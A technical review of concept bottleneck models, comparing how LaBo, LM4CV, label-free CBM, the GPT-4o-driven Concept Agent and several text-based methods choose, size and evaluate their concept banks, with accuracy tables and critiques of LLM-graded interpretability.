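1. Start with a dictionary of K vectors, each as long as a CLIP embedding. Together they turn an image into K scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from those scores.
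2. Train the vectors and the linear layer together to classify the training images, with a penalty on vectors that stray from the embeddings of real phrases.
3. Go through the vectors in order. For each one, take the phrase in the pool whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it, skipping phrases already taken.
4. Discard the vectors, score the images on the K chosen phrases, and train the final layer on those scores.

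The penalty in step 2 is needed because a vector trained only to classify could point somewhere no phrase comes near. The training loss is L_ce + λ × (average of M(e) over the K vectors), where L_ce is the usual classification loss and M(e) is the Mahalanobis distance:

M(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of the phrases' embeddings and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A vector 0.1 away from the mean in the first direction is at distance 1, where real phrases often lie, but a vector 0.1 away in the second direction is at distance 10, where they almost never do.

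The penalty pulls every vector towards the same average, so it keeps them in the general region of real text without bringing any close to a particular phrase. On CUB, it raised accuracy from 55.88% to 60.27% with 32 concepts and from 60.73% to 64.25% with 64. With 8 and 16 concepts, it lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point. The figures Yan and colleagues report elsewhere for those two sizes match the version without the penalty.

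### LM4CV against LaBo and simple baselines

LaBo needs at least one concept per class, so it can't build a bank of 32 concepts for the 200 species in CUB. Yan and colleagues compared the two systems directly at larger sizes.

| Concepts (K) | LM4CV | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 60.27% | not possible |
| 200 | 63.88% | 60.93% |
| 400 | 64.05% | 62.61% |

LM4CV's lead halves between 200 and 400 concepts. Its accuracy hardly depends on the number of concepts in this range, since 64 concepts had already given 64.25%. Accuracy can still go higher, as the bank of 512 in the random-word experiment reached 67.64%.

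Yan and colleagues also tried four simple ways of choosing from the same pool. Uniform sampling takes phrases at random. K-means sorts the phrases' embeddings into K clusters and takes the phrase nearest each centre. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the K main directions in which the embeddings vary and takes the phrases closest to those. The last method takes the phrases with the highest average CLIP score over all images.

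| | CUB, K = 8 | CUB, K = 16 | CUB, K = 32 | CIFAR-100, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% | 66.30% |
| Uniform sampling | 7.02% | 25.98% | 40.58% | 64.34% |
| K-means | 16.83% | 21.02% | 32.76% | 64.41% |
| SVD | 6.52% | 20.02% | 35.83% | 64.99% |
| Highest average score | 4.73% | 9.72% | 18.00% | 62.79% |

Choosing the concepts with the highest average score does worst throughout, presumably because it favours phrases that fit every image. K-means, which is meant to give variety, does worse than random selection with 16 or 32 concepts on CUB. Yan and colleagues explain that a classifier needs phrases that distinguish the classes, and phrases that differ most as text may not do that. For example, k-means would select a phrase from a cluster about birdsong, even though images don't show song.

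On CIFAR-100, 32 concepts chosen at random come within two points of the 32 chosen by LM4CV. The dataset's classes are as varied as beds, tractors and kangaroos, so many different phrases can help to separate them. Careful selection seems to matter most when the bank is small and the classes look alike.

LM4CV doesn't remove near-duplicates either. Of the 32 phrases it chose for CUB, six mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". Step 3 excludes phrases that have already been chosen, but not rewordings of them. If two learned vectors are both closest to "distinctive white throat", the second gets the next closest phrase, which is likely to be a paraphrase. Another of the 32 phrases begins "male mallards have a green head", although the mallard is one of the species to be identified.

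People noticed only a modest difference in quality between concepts chosen by LM4CV and concepts sampled at random from the pool. Yan and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of four-concept sets for CIFAR-10, one of each kind. The workers preferred LM4CV's set in 31.6% of the judgements and the random set in 19.0%, and called the rest a tie.

### Label-free CBM: a large bank with few weights

Oikarinen and colleagues don't search for a small bank. They control how many concepts each class uses, by training the final layer to minimise

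classification loss + λ [a Σ|w| + (1 − a) ½ Σw²],

where the sums run over all the weights w. This is the elastic net, with the L1 part first and a = 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues adjust λ until each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

The L1 part is what produces exact zeros. Suppose a single weight would be v without any penalty, and changing it to w adds ½(w − v)² to the classification loss. With λ = 0.5, the best values of w are these:

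| Weight without penalty | L1 only | L2 only | Elastic net, a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

An L1 penalty pulls a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so a weight that contributes little to the classification ends up at exactly zero. The pull of an L2 penalty weakens as the weight shrinks, so it makes weights smaller without removing them.

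This leaves the bank large because the penalty applies to each weight separately, and a concept drops out only if its weights for all classes are zero. The average concept is still used for about eight classes on ImageNet and roughly 24 to 33 species on CUB. Removing whole concepts would require a penalty that treats all of a concept's weights as one group.

Compared with a dense final layer, a sparse one loses 1.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on ImageNet, 2.8 on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on Places365. It loses nothing on CUB, because the dense layer overfits. But sparsity makes the model's explanations readable. When the dense ImageNet model classified a photograph of a poodle, its ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the total, and most of the rest was spread over 4,512 other terms.

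### Where the three systems stand in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reran all three on eleven datasets with a ViT-L/14 backbone, alongside their own method, PS-CBM, which merges concepts with similar scores.

| | Mean accuracy | Mean size of bank | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 85.6% | 8,241 | 82.0% |
| LM4CV | 83.5% | 824 | 79.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 83.0% | 787 | 77.4% |
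| PS-CBM | 87.4% | 497 | 85.3% |
| Linear classifier without concepts | 86.8% | – | 84.5% |

LaBo is the most accurate of the three older systems, but it uses about ten times as many concepts as the other two. LM4CV's banks were again too large to test its search. Their average size of 824 concepts works out to five per class, which would mean 1,000 for CUB, more than the 768 dimensions of a ViT-L/14 embedding.

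Label-free CBM is the one that still appears regularly as a baseline in the most recent papers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) runs its official code, and *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among four systems compared with its own. Changing the backbone makes label-free CBM easy to beat. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 84.39% on CUB using DINO-v2, a newer image network, ten points above label-free CBM's 74.31%. The same method got 72.79% with ResNet-50 and 69.70% with ViT-B/16, both below label-free CBM.

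The elastic net has remained in use more than the model it came with. PS-CBM and CBM-Suite, by Tapli and colleagues, both use it to train the final layer. Some researchers have moved away from concept lists written by language models. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) test five models that need no concept labels, but none of the three older systems. They also observe that evaluations often ignore the size of the concept set.

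### Missing concepts go unnoticed

A person still sets the size in each system, through LaBo's k, LM4CV's K or label-free CBM's λ. The size of label-free CBM's bank also depends on the prompts. Its bank for CUB has 211 concepts, while its bank for CIFAR-100, with half as many classes, has 824. This is mainly because Oikarinen and colleagues used only one of their three GPT-3 prompts for CUB.

A bigger problem is that a selection method can only choose from its pool. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) define a concept set as sufficient if knowing the answers for all its concepts gives the same label probabilities as knowing the image itself. None of the three systems checks this. LaBo's coverage term measures only how well the chosen phrases cover the pool, so if GPT-3 never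 mentioned the cardinal's crest, a set without a crest can still have perfect coverage.

Yan and colleagues' experiments with different pools show that the search returns a full set of 32 phrases even when the pool is poor. They built one pool of 440 entries, such as "red round wings", from colours, shapes and body parts suggested by ChatGPT. With 32 concepts from this pool, accuracy on CUB was 47.46%, compared with 60.27% for the usual pool, which GPT-3 had written for the birds. A pool that GPT-3 had written for the ImageNet classes did just as well as the usual one, at 60.41%. A low similarity between a learned vector and its nearest phrase might reveal that the pool lacks something, but the search accepts the nearest phrase however poor the match is.

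Accuracy doesn't reliably show that a concept is missing from the pool either. Without another pool for comparison, an accuracy of 47.46% could equally result from CLIP's scores or the backbone. In a large bank, accuracy may not fall at all, since unrelated concepts can make up for the missing one.

Oikarinen and colleagues found missing concepts by examining their ImageNet model's mistakes. For example, it confused a barn spider with a European garden spider because no concept in the bank separated the two. They note that such differences may be hard to put into words, and did not fix these errors because adding a concept means retraining both the concept layer and the final layer.

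## Can a language-model agent settle the number of concepts by itself?

LaBo, LM4CV and label-free CBM each build their concept bank in one pass, and none of them queries the language model again after testing the concepts. Jiang and colleagues' Concept Agent does, with the aim of finding the best number of concepts automatically. The program has GPT-4o propose concepts, trains a small model on them, deletes those that seem to do nothing, and requests new ones where it fails to distinguish two labels. It stops when it finds nothing left to fix. On six datasets it ended with about as many concepts as labels, but much of that result follows from how the agent works and its settings.

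### A separate score for every label

In an ordinary CBM, "black wings" gets one score per photograph. Every class uses that score and puts its own weight on it. Jiang and colleagues think this treats the classes too evenly, since a concept can matter more for one class than for another. The weights already allow for that, but their conditional concept bottleneck model (CoCoBM) goes further and measures the concept again for each candidate label. To score "black wings" on the assumption that the bird is a scarlet tanager, it gives CLIP's text network the sequence

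[t₁] [t₂] … [t₈] [scarlet tanager] [black wings]

and takes the dot product of the resulting text embedding with the image embedding. The eight t's are vectors that stand in for words, and training sets their values. All labels and concepts share the same eight, which Jiang and colleagues intend as a safeguard against leakage.

With M concepts and N labels, each photograph gets N × M scores instead of M. A bank of 200 concepts gives 40,000 scores per photograph for the 200 species in CUB. The total for the scarlet tanager uses only the 200 scores computed for that label.

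Scoring each concept separately for every class makes interventions awkward. In an ordinary CBM, a user who sees black wings in the photograph corrects one score. A CoCoBM has 200 scores for "black wings", one per species, and it isn't obvious what the score for "black wings, if this is a cardinal" should be.

### Blocking false pairs

A CoCoBM can give a high score to a concept that is false of the label, such as black wings for a cardinal. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues add what they call an editable matrix, E, with a row for each label and a column for each concept. GPT-4o fills it in by answering a multiple-choice question about every pair: is this feature critical for recognising the class in photos, does it appear occasionally, or is it unrelated? If GPT-4o answers "unrelated" for label j and concept k, then Eⱼₖ = 1. Otherwise Eⱼₖ = 0. The model then replaces the score s of every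 blocked pair:

s becomes min(s, 0) wherever Eⱼₖ = 1.

Suppose GPT-4o says that black wings are unrelated to cardinals. A score of 0.3 for that pair then drops to 0, while a score of −0.1 stays as it is. (One passage in the paper states the coding the other way round, which would block the true pairs. The formulas give the version that makes sense.)

The matrix is the same for every photograph. It records GPT-4o's answers about cardinals in general, so it doesn't show whether a particular cardinal's crest is visible. Filling it in is also expensive, because 200 concepts and 200 labels require 40,000 questions. Jiang and colleagues tried using CLIP to shortlist which concept-label pairs to ask about, but the agent then needed so many more rounds that the total cost went up.

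### The agent's loop

The agent works as follows:

1. Choose sample images. For each label, k-means sorts the training images into clusters by their CLIP embeddings, and the cluster centres supply the samples. Jiang and colleagues use 16, apparently per label, and keep the same ones in every round.
2. Generate candidates. GPT-4o lists visual features that distinguish a class from others of its kind, such as a cardinal from other birds. Each feature has to describe one visible aspect and may not contain the class name.
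3. Select concepts from the candidates with LM4CV's search, as many as there were labels in the prompts.
4. Have GPT-4o vet every new pair of concept and label for the matrix.
5. Train a CoCoBM on the sample images and record its concept scores on a validation set.
6. Delete the redundant concepts.
7. Look for labels that the remaining concepts can't identify. If there are any, return to step 2 for those labels only. If there are none, train the final CoCoBM on the full dataset.

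The agent keeps lists of the concepts it has generated and deleted and the pairs it has vetted. When it prompts GPT-4o about a class again, it includes the deleted concepts so that GPT-4o doesn't repeat them. In later rounds, the search in step 3 treats all the labels that need no help as a single class.

A similar loop in *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) finds the classes that a model often confuses and has a language model revise the concepts for those classes. The Concept Agent doesn't check which images the model gets wrong, since steps 6 and 7 use only the concept scores.

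### How the agent judges concepts and labels

The agent determines which labels each concept is active for. Within each photograph, it divides the concept's positive scores by the largest positive score and its negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one. If "red plumage" scores 0.4 for the cardinal, 0.3 for the scarlet tanager and −0.2 for the goldfinch, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.75 and −1. The agent then averages each label's rescaled scores over all the validation photographs. The concept is active for a label if that label's average is above a threshold tₐ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.1.

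The agent deletes a concept in two cases:

- The concept is active for no label.
- Another concept is active for exactly the same labels, and their averages for those labels differ by less than tₘ = 0.3 in total. The agent keeps the concept with the larger sum.

A label is unidentifiable if no concept is active for it, or if another label has exactly the same set of active concepts.

In this invented example, the agent has four concepts for three species:

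| Concept | Cardinal | Scarlet tanager | Goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| red plumage | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| scarlet feathers | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.60 |
| yellow body | −0.60 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| white eye ring | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.60 |

The agent deletes "white eye ring" because it is active for no species. "Red plumage" and "scarlet feathers" are both active for the cardinal and the tanager, and they differ by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the agent deletes "scarlet feathers", which has the smaller sum. With a threshold of 0.1, it would have kept both.

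The cardinal and the tanager now have the same single active concept, "red plumage". The agent asks GPT-4o how to tell the two apart and selects two new concepts, because the prompt was about two labels. Suppose these are "pointed crest", active only for the cardinal, and "black wings", active for the tanager and the goldfinch. Every species now has its own set of active concepts, and the agent stops with four concepts.

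Two concepts, "red plumage" and "black wings", would have passed the same test, because the cardinal has only the first, the goldfinch has only the second and the tanager has both. The agent doesn't find this smaller bank because it compares concepts only in pairs. It never tries removing a concept to see whether the rest still identify the labels.

The duplicate test is also less likely to catch duplicates among broad concepts than among narrow ones, because its limit of 0.3 applies to the sum of the differences over all active labels. Two concepts that are active for one species count as duplicates if they differ by less than 0.3, but two that are active for 30 species must differ by less than 0.01 on average. Two wordings of "brown wings" are therefore likely to both be kept on a dataset of birds, even though language models repeat themselves most on widely shared features.

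Conversely, the agent can delete a narrow concept as a duplicate even though it describes a different feature. Suppose GPT-4o approves "pointed crest" and "black face mask" for the cardinal and for no other species. The matrix then keeps the scores of all other species at or below zero, so when the cardinal's score is positive, it is the only positive one, and rescaling turns it into exactly 1. If this happens in nearly every photograph, both concepts average close to 1 for the cardinal, and the agent deletes one of them, although a person checking the prediction would want to know about both.

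The matrix therefore determines part of the outcome before the agent looks at any scores, because a pair that GPT-4o rejects never scores above zero and so can never become active.

### From ten concepts to nine on CIFAR-10

Jiang and colleagues describe one run in detail, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The first round prompts GPT-4o about all ten classes, so by the agent's rule it selects ten concepts. The run ends after four rounds with nine concepts.

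The agent removed concepts that weren't active for any class. GPT-4o had proposed them from the class names alone, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some didn't appear in the images and that CLIP failed to detect others. The agent also removed concepts that behaved alike, even though LM4CV's search had picked them. Some of these deletions left a class with no active concept, so the agent had to request more.

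The confused classes were mostly ones that people would also find similar: cat and dog, automobile and truck, and bird and airplane. The agent identifies these pairs and tries to fix the confusion, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues had to go through the model's mistakes by hand to find missing concepts in label-free CBM.

Nine concepts are a small bank, about a sixteenth of what label-free CBM uses on the same dataset. But four could be enough to pass the agent's own test, because four concepts allow 15 different non-empty sets of active concepts and there are only ten classes. Real concepts may not divide the classes so neatly, and the model might be less accurate with four. We can't tell from this run, because the agent never tried a bank of four.

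### Accuracy on six datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and datasets of food, flowers and pets, using the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP throughout. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate their model was than each alternative on average. The comparison with one LaBo concept per label covers five of the datasets.

| Compared with | Concepts | Difference |
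|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 1 per label | +6.15 |
| LaBo | 3 per label | +0.51 |
| LM4CV | 1 per label | +5.97 |
| LM4CV | 2 per label | +3.21 |
| Label-free CBM | many more | +1.36 |
| Prompt learning | none | −2.44 |
| Linear classifier on the embeddings | none | −3.45 |

The agent's bank is about six points ahead of LaBo and LM4CV at equal size, but calling the sizes equal is misleading. A CoCoBM scores each concept separately for every label, using the label's name each time, while LaBo and LM4CV score each concept once, without a class name.

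Prompt learning trains a few vectors in front of each class name, eight in the version in the table, and predicts the class whose text best matches the photograph. A CoCoBM's input has the same form, with a concept added at the end. Prompt learning uses no concepts and is 2.44 points more accurate than the CoCoBM, so the label names alone could account for the CoCoBM's whole lead over LaBo and LM4CV.

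Comparing the agent's first concept bank with its last, using the same kind of model, is a better measure of what the agent contributes. Jiang and colleagues call the first bank static, because GPT-4o wrote it without feedback, and the last dynamic. Their interpretability score comes from a language model that grades the explanations.

| | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, static bank | 72.67% | 87.45% | 85.31% |
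| Accuracy, dynamic bank | 74.63% | 89.51% | 85.23% |
| Interpretability, static bank | 67.90% | 70.59% | 70.89% |
| Interpretability, dynamic bank | 79.30% | 82.35% | 80.00% |

Revising the bank raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points on these three datasets, a useful gain but far less than six points. Interpretability rose by 10.8 points.

### How a language model grades the explanations

The interpretability score averages two parts, each with five multiple-choice questions per label. The grader, GPT-4-turbo, is another OpenAI model. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts.

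Jiang and colleagues explain a label by averaging its rescaled positive score for each concept over the validation photographs, then ranking the concepts by their averages. The explanation for the Newfoundland dog, for example, lists seven concepts.

The first part of the test measures truthfulness, or whether the listed features agree with the facts about the class. The five questions use shorter and shorter versions of the list, from all the concepts with positive scores down to only the strongest. The grader can answer that the list mostly agrees with the facts or mostly doesn't.

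In the second part, distinguishability, the grader sees the features without the label and chooses which of five classes they describe. The wrong answers are classes with similar names in two questions, classes that look similar according to CLIP in another two, and random classes in one.

The agent's models average 81.59% on truthfulness and 73.34% on distinguishability, or 77.46% overall. Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of about 30% over LM4CV with two concepts per label.

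The grader sees no photographs in either part, so it can judge whether cardinals have crests but not whether the model detected a crest. If the model mistakes a tanager for a cardinal, its explanation can still be a true description of cardinals. The test therefore measures whether the concepts fit the label in general. That is useful for evaluating a concept bank, but it is little help in explaining why the model classified a given photograph as it did.

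Jiang and colleagues also don't report checking the grader against people. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different test, which gives graders the photograph, the true class, the predicted class and the model's top five concepts. It collected 2,700 human judgements on 900 pairs of explanations and compared them with the scores of five openly available models. Where people clearly preferred one explanation, the five models' combined scores agreed with them 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same scoring scale, the individual models' scores agreed 45.5% to 63.3% of the time, and three of the five did worse than guessing. GPT-4-turbo may be a better judge than these fairly small models, but their results vary enough that a single grader needs checking.

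Even people find such comparisons difficult. In the study by Karadag and colleagues, all three annotators gave the same answer for only 31.4% of the pairs. When all three preferred the same member of a pair, the combined scores matched their choice 83.3% of the time.

### What happens without the matrix

The most revealing experiment in the paper removes the editable matrix and leaves the rest of the system in place.

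| | Accuracy, with matrix | Accuracy, without | Interpretability, with matrix | Interpretability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.63% | 76.95% | 79.30% | 39.60% |
| Flowers | 89.51% | 89.61% | 82.35% | 35.59% |
| Pets | 89.62% | 89.94% | 68.92% | 39.46% |

Accuracy rises slightly on all three datasets, including by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, but interpretability falls by roughly half. The explanations without the matrix score close to chance, since random answers would average 50% on the truthfulness questions and 20% on the distinguishability questions, or 35% overall.

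Without a check on whether its scores match the facts, the CoCoBM gives positive scores to many concepts that are false of the label, and it classifies at least as well as it does with one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that scoring concepts separately for each label improves accuracy but does little for interpretability without such a check.

Much of the gain from the matrix comes from how the test works. An explanation lists only concepts with positive scores, and the matrix prevents a concept from scoring positively for a label if GPT-4o classified the two as unrelated. Every concept GPT-4-turbo is given has therefore already passed GPT-4o's check for the same label. The two models come from the same company and probably make some of the same errors about birds and dogs. If GPT-4o wrongly classifies a species as having a crest, GPT-4-turbo may well do the same.

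The agent's stopping rule helps with the test in a similar way, because it requires each label to have at least one active concept and no two labels to have the same set of active concepts. This makes it easier for the grader to match a list to its class, and could explain some of the 10.8 points that the dynamic bank gains over the static one.

A simple control would keep the matrix but replace the scores of the approved pairs with random positive numbers. The explanations would then contain only approved concepts, although the model would have learned nothing from the photographs. If they still scored around 75%, the test would be measuring GPT-4o's knowledge of the classes and not the basis of the model's predictions. Jiang and colleagues don't report this control, but they did train the CoCoBM on different numbers of sample images. Accuracy rose with the number of images, while interpretability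 hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the explanations depended little on what the model had learned from the images.

The matrix might still help other systems, since it doesn't need conditional scores. An ordinary CBM already has a separate weight for each pair of concept and label. If its concept scores are never negative, forbidding positive weights on the pairs that GPT-4o rejects would have much the same effect, and "black wings" would keep a single score that a user could check and correct. This would also allow a fairer comparison with LaBo and LM4CV, whose explanations went to the grader without such vetting.

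### The label's name inside the score

Putting the label's name into every concept score makes it hard to know what the score measures. A photograph of a cardinal will match "cardinal, pointed crest" fairly well even if the crest is flat, because it matches "cardinal".

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, measured how strongly CLIP responds to each part of such a phrase. On their scale, a photograph and a fully matching phrase score about 19 to 27, depending on the dataset. Replacing the label with a wrong one lowered the score by an average of 5.91 over six datasets. Replacing only the description with a wrong one, as in "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by 0.23. On flowers, the wrong descriptions scored slightly higher than the right ones.

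In other experiments with CLIP, accuracy also depended mostly on the class name. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared phrases that combined a class name with either GPT-3's descriptions or random words and characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.56% with the descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. On CUB, it was 52.47% and 52.38%, respectively. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the class names and kept the descriptions, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.47% to 15.50%.

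Class names also distort measures of how good the descriptions are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares several ways of writing descriptions by measuring how well the descriptions align with the images. It finds clear trends when the descriptions stand alone, but no consistent pattern when each one begins with the class name.

None of these experiments trained a CoCoBM, whose eight learned vectors could make CLIP more sensitive to the concept. The descriptions are still informative, since 15.50% is far above chance for a task with 1,000 classes. Gare and colleagues raised accuracy to 19.40% by using training images to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool. With a much larger pool and no limit on the number per class, they reached 45.53%. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, used the class name once and kept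 it out of the descriptions. In that setting, accuracy on CUB was 53.80% with at most five well-chosen descriptions per class, compared with 51.79% with up to 13 assigned by a language model.

The obvious test for a CoCoBM is to replace the concepts with random words and keep the label names. If accuracy stayed the same, the concepts would be contributing nothing to it. Jiang and colleagues tested random words in a bank of 512, a size at which even an ordinary CBM does well without meaningful concepts. They don't report this test with one concept per label, the size their agent recommends.

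### Is one concept per label the right number?

The agent's result of about one concept per label depends heavily on how many concepts it selects in the first round. It starts with exactly as many concepts as there are labels, and in each later round it adds one for every label that still needs another. These additions and the deletions didn't change the total much. If the agent started with three concepts per label, the deletion tests might not bring the bank back to the same size, since they remove only inactive concepts and near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues say that the match between the number of concepts and the number of labels holds "under our configuration".

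The number of concepts also depends on the two thresholds. Raising tₐ makes fewer concepts active, so the agent deletes more concepts but also finds more labels with no active concept. Raising tₘ makes it treat more pairs as duplicates. Jiang and colleagues chose tₐ by experiment and don't report how either threshold changes the size of the final bank. GPT-4o's answers also vary from run to run, which they acknowledge as an open problem, so the same settings could produce banks of different sizes.

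The agent's banks fall between log₂ n and d concepts, the range that Jiang and colleagues consider reasonable. But for CUB that range is 8 to 512, so almost any plausible number of concepts would fall within it.

Other results suggest that the best number of concepts needn't grow in proportion to the number of labels. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) tests a CBM that builds its concept bank from image embeddings. The model's average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes, levels off at about 300 concepts, and even 50 give reasonable results. The paper states that the number of concepts required doesn't depend on the number of classes, but an average over three datasets can't establish that by itself.

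To show that the agent's number of concepts is optimal, Jiang and colleagues would have to keep the CoCoBM fixed and vary the size of its concept bank, ideally with a grader that sees the photographs. If accuracy and interpretability both levelled off near the point where the agent stops, that would be good evidence for its stopping rule. The published results can't show this because they compare the agent's final bank with its first draft, which has one concept per label, and with other systems that score concepts differently.

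## How do other methods find missing concepts and decide when to stop?

The Concept Agent looks for missing concepts where it can't tell two labels apart, and it stops when it finds no more such pairs. The table compares five other systems that look elsewhere for missing concepts.

| System | Where it looks for missing concepts | When it stops | Concepts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res-CBM (2024) | In what the bank fails to capture of the embedding | When it has named all of its spare vectors | 247 and 387 |
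| Text Bottleneck Models (2023) | In examples the model gets wrong | After 10 rounds, in a later version | At most one more per round |
| CT-CBM (2025) | In the topics of the training texts | When an extra branch without concepts adds little accuracy | 12–19 |
| BC-LLM (2025) | In phrases that predict the label better than the current concepts do | After about five passes over a bank of fixed size | 4–10 |
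| M-CBM (2026) | Inside a network trained without concepts | When it has named the features that matter to that network | 73–2,648 |

Of these five, only CT-CBM settles the number by adding concepts until the classifier no longer seems to need more.

### Naming what the bank leaves out

Res-CBM, by Shang and colleagues, starts from an existing concept bank and works as follows:

1. Add D free vectors, each as long as a CLIP embedding and with random starting values. Every image gets a score on each vector, just as it does on a concept, but the vectors have no names yet.
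2. For each batch of images, first train the final-layer weights of the named concepts alone. Then freeze those weights, and train the free vectors and their own weights to correct the remaining errors.
3. Remove one free vector and add a new one, which starts near the average of the bank's concept embeddings. Train it to help with classification, with a penalty of 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the five closest words in a candidate pool.
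4. Repeat step 3 until no free vectors remain.

The candidate concepts are nouns and adjectives from descriptions of everyday scenes. In one example, the model confused honeybees with dragonflies until it found the concept "nectar", and peaches with hawthorns until it found "rough".

Shang and colleagues started with 237 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 372 for CIFAR-100, mostly from a graph of everyday knowledge, then added 10 and 15 more, respectively. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 67.9%, compared with 70.0% for a linear classifier on the embeddings. The method helped most when the starting concepts were poor. On a dataset of fruit, the added concepts raised accuracy from 43.6% to 66.2%. On CUB the gain was smaller, from 59.9% to 62.4%, below the 65.1% of a model trained on the crowdworkers' attributes. Everyday nouns and adjectives rarely capture the differences between similar birds, and Shang and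 colleagues describe building a pool of candidate concepts for such datasets as an unsolved problem.

The user sets D and can use step 2 to choose it. When Shang and colleagues added free vectors to label-free CBM on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at about 15 vectors. Since both layers are linear, this suggests that the model's 143 concepts had missed about 15 useful directions in the embedding. It doesn't show whether any words describe those directions.

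The names Res-CBM gives its learned vectors may also be imprecise. Its penalty only pulls each vector towards five words at once, so a vector called "nectar" may lie somewhere between "nectar" and four other words. LM4CV discards its learned vectors and scores images with the chosen phrases themselves, but the published description of Res-CBM includes no such step.

### Showing the language model its mistakes

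A more direct way to find a missing concept is to show a language model what the classifier got wrong. Text Bottleneck Models, which Ludan and colleagues introduced in 2023, do this for texts, using concepts such as "service" and "food quality" to judge sentiment. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes the method as training the classifier on the full dataset in each round, then extracting further concepts from the examples with the highest loss.

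GPT-4 also decides which concepts apply to each text, including new texts the finished model has to classify. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this takes several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited the tests to about 250 texts from each dataset.

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes two further weaknesses. A language model can read only a few misclassified examples at a time, so its suggestions may fit few others. A method that only adds concepts also can't revise a poor choice from an earlier round. The paper compares its own system, BC-LLM, with a method of this kind that runs for ten rounds and adds at most one concept in each.

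### Stopping when an extra branch no longer helps

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of completeness to set the number of concepts. A concept bank is complete if it is the smallest one for which nearly every text in the dataset contains at least one of the concepts and the model roughly matches the original classifier's accuracy.

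This is looser than Chan and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, which requires matching label probabilities, and it is easier to test. CT-CBM starts from a language model already fine-tuned to classify the texts, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Have a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, list the topics of each text. Cluster similar topics into candidate concepts, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". The method also accepts candidates from elsewhere.
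2. Score each candidate by multiplying two numbers. One measures how much the classifier relies on the concept, and the other how well a simple linear rule can detect it in the classifier's embeddings.
3. Group the candidates that tend to occur in the same texts. Taking high-scoring concepts from different groups, build a first bank that covers at least 99% of the training texts.
4. Train two models on this bank. One is an ordinary CBM, and the other has an extra branch that goes straight from the embedding to the label without using any concepts.
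5. If the ordinary model reaches at least 95% of the other model's accuracy, stop and discard the branch. Otherwise add one concept from each group and return to step 4.

The table shows results with BERT, a widely used language model, as the original classifier. The candidates all came from C3M, an earlier system that uses all of them.

| Dataset | BERT, no concepts | C3M | CT-CBM | Candidates | Kept by CT-CBM |
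|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 41 | 12 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 63 | 18 |
| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 68 | 14 |

CT-CBM matched C3M's accuracy fairly closely with less than a third of the concepts, so most of the candidates were unnecessary for classification. It also detected its concepts more accurately than C3M did on all five datasets.

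The stopping rule can be met even when the candidate pool lacks something the task needs, as apparently happened with the medical abstracts. CT-CBM stopped at 15 concepts and scored 56.7%, compared with 62.7% for BERT. C3M did no better with all 57 concepts, so adding more from the same pool apparently wouldn't have closed the gap. The rule compares CT-CBM with the version that has the extra branch, not with BERT. Since CT-CBM reached only 90% of BERT's score, the version with the branch had presumably fallen short of BERT too.

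The bank isn't necessarily the smallest possible either. When Bhan and colleagues skipped the grouping in step 3 and chose concepts by score alone, the same stopping rule gave 19, 26 and 24 concepts on three datasets instead of 12, 18 and 14, with almost the same accuracy. Concepts that occur in the same texts are often redundant, so a method that adds several of them needs more concepts to meet the stopping rule.

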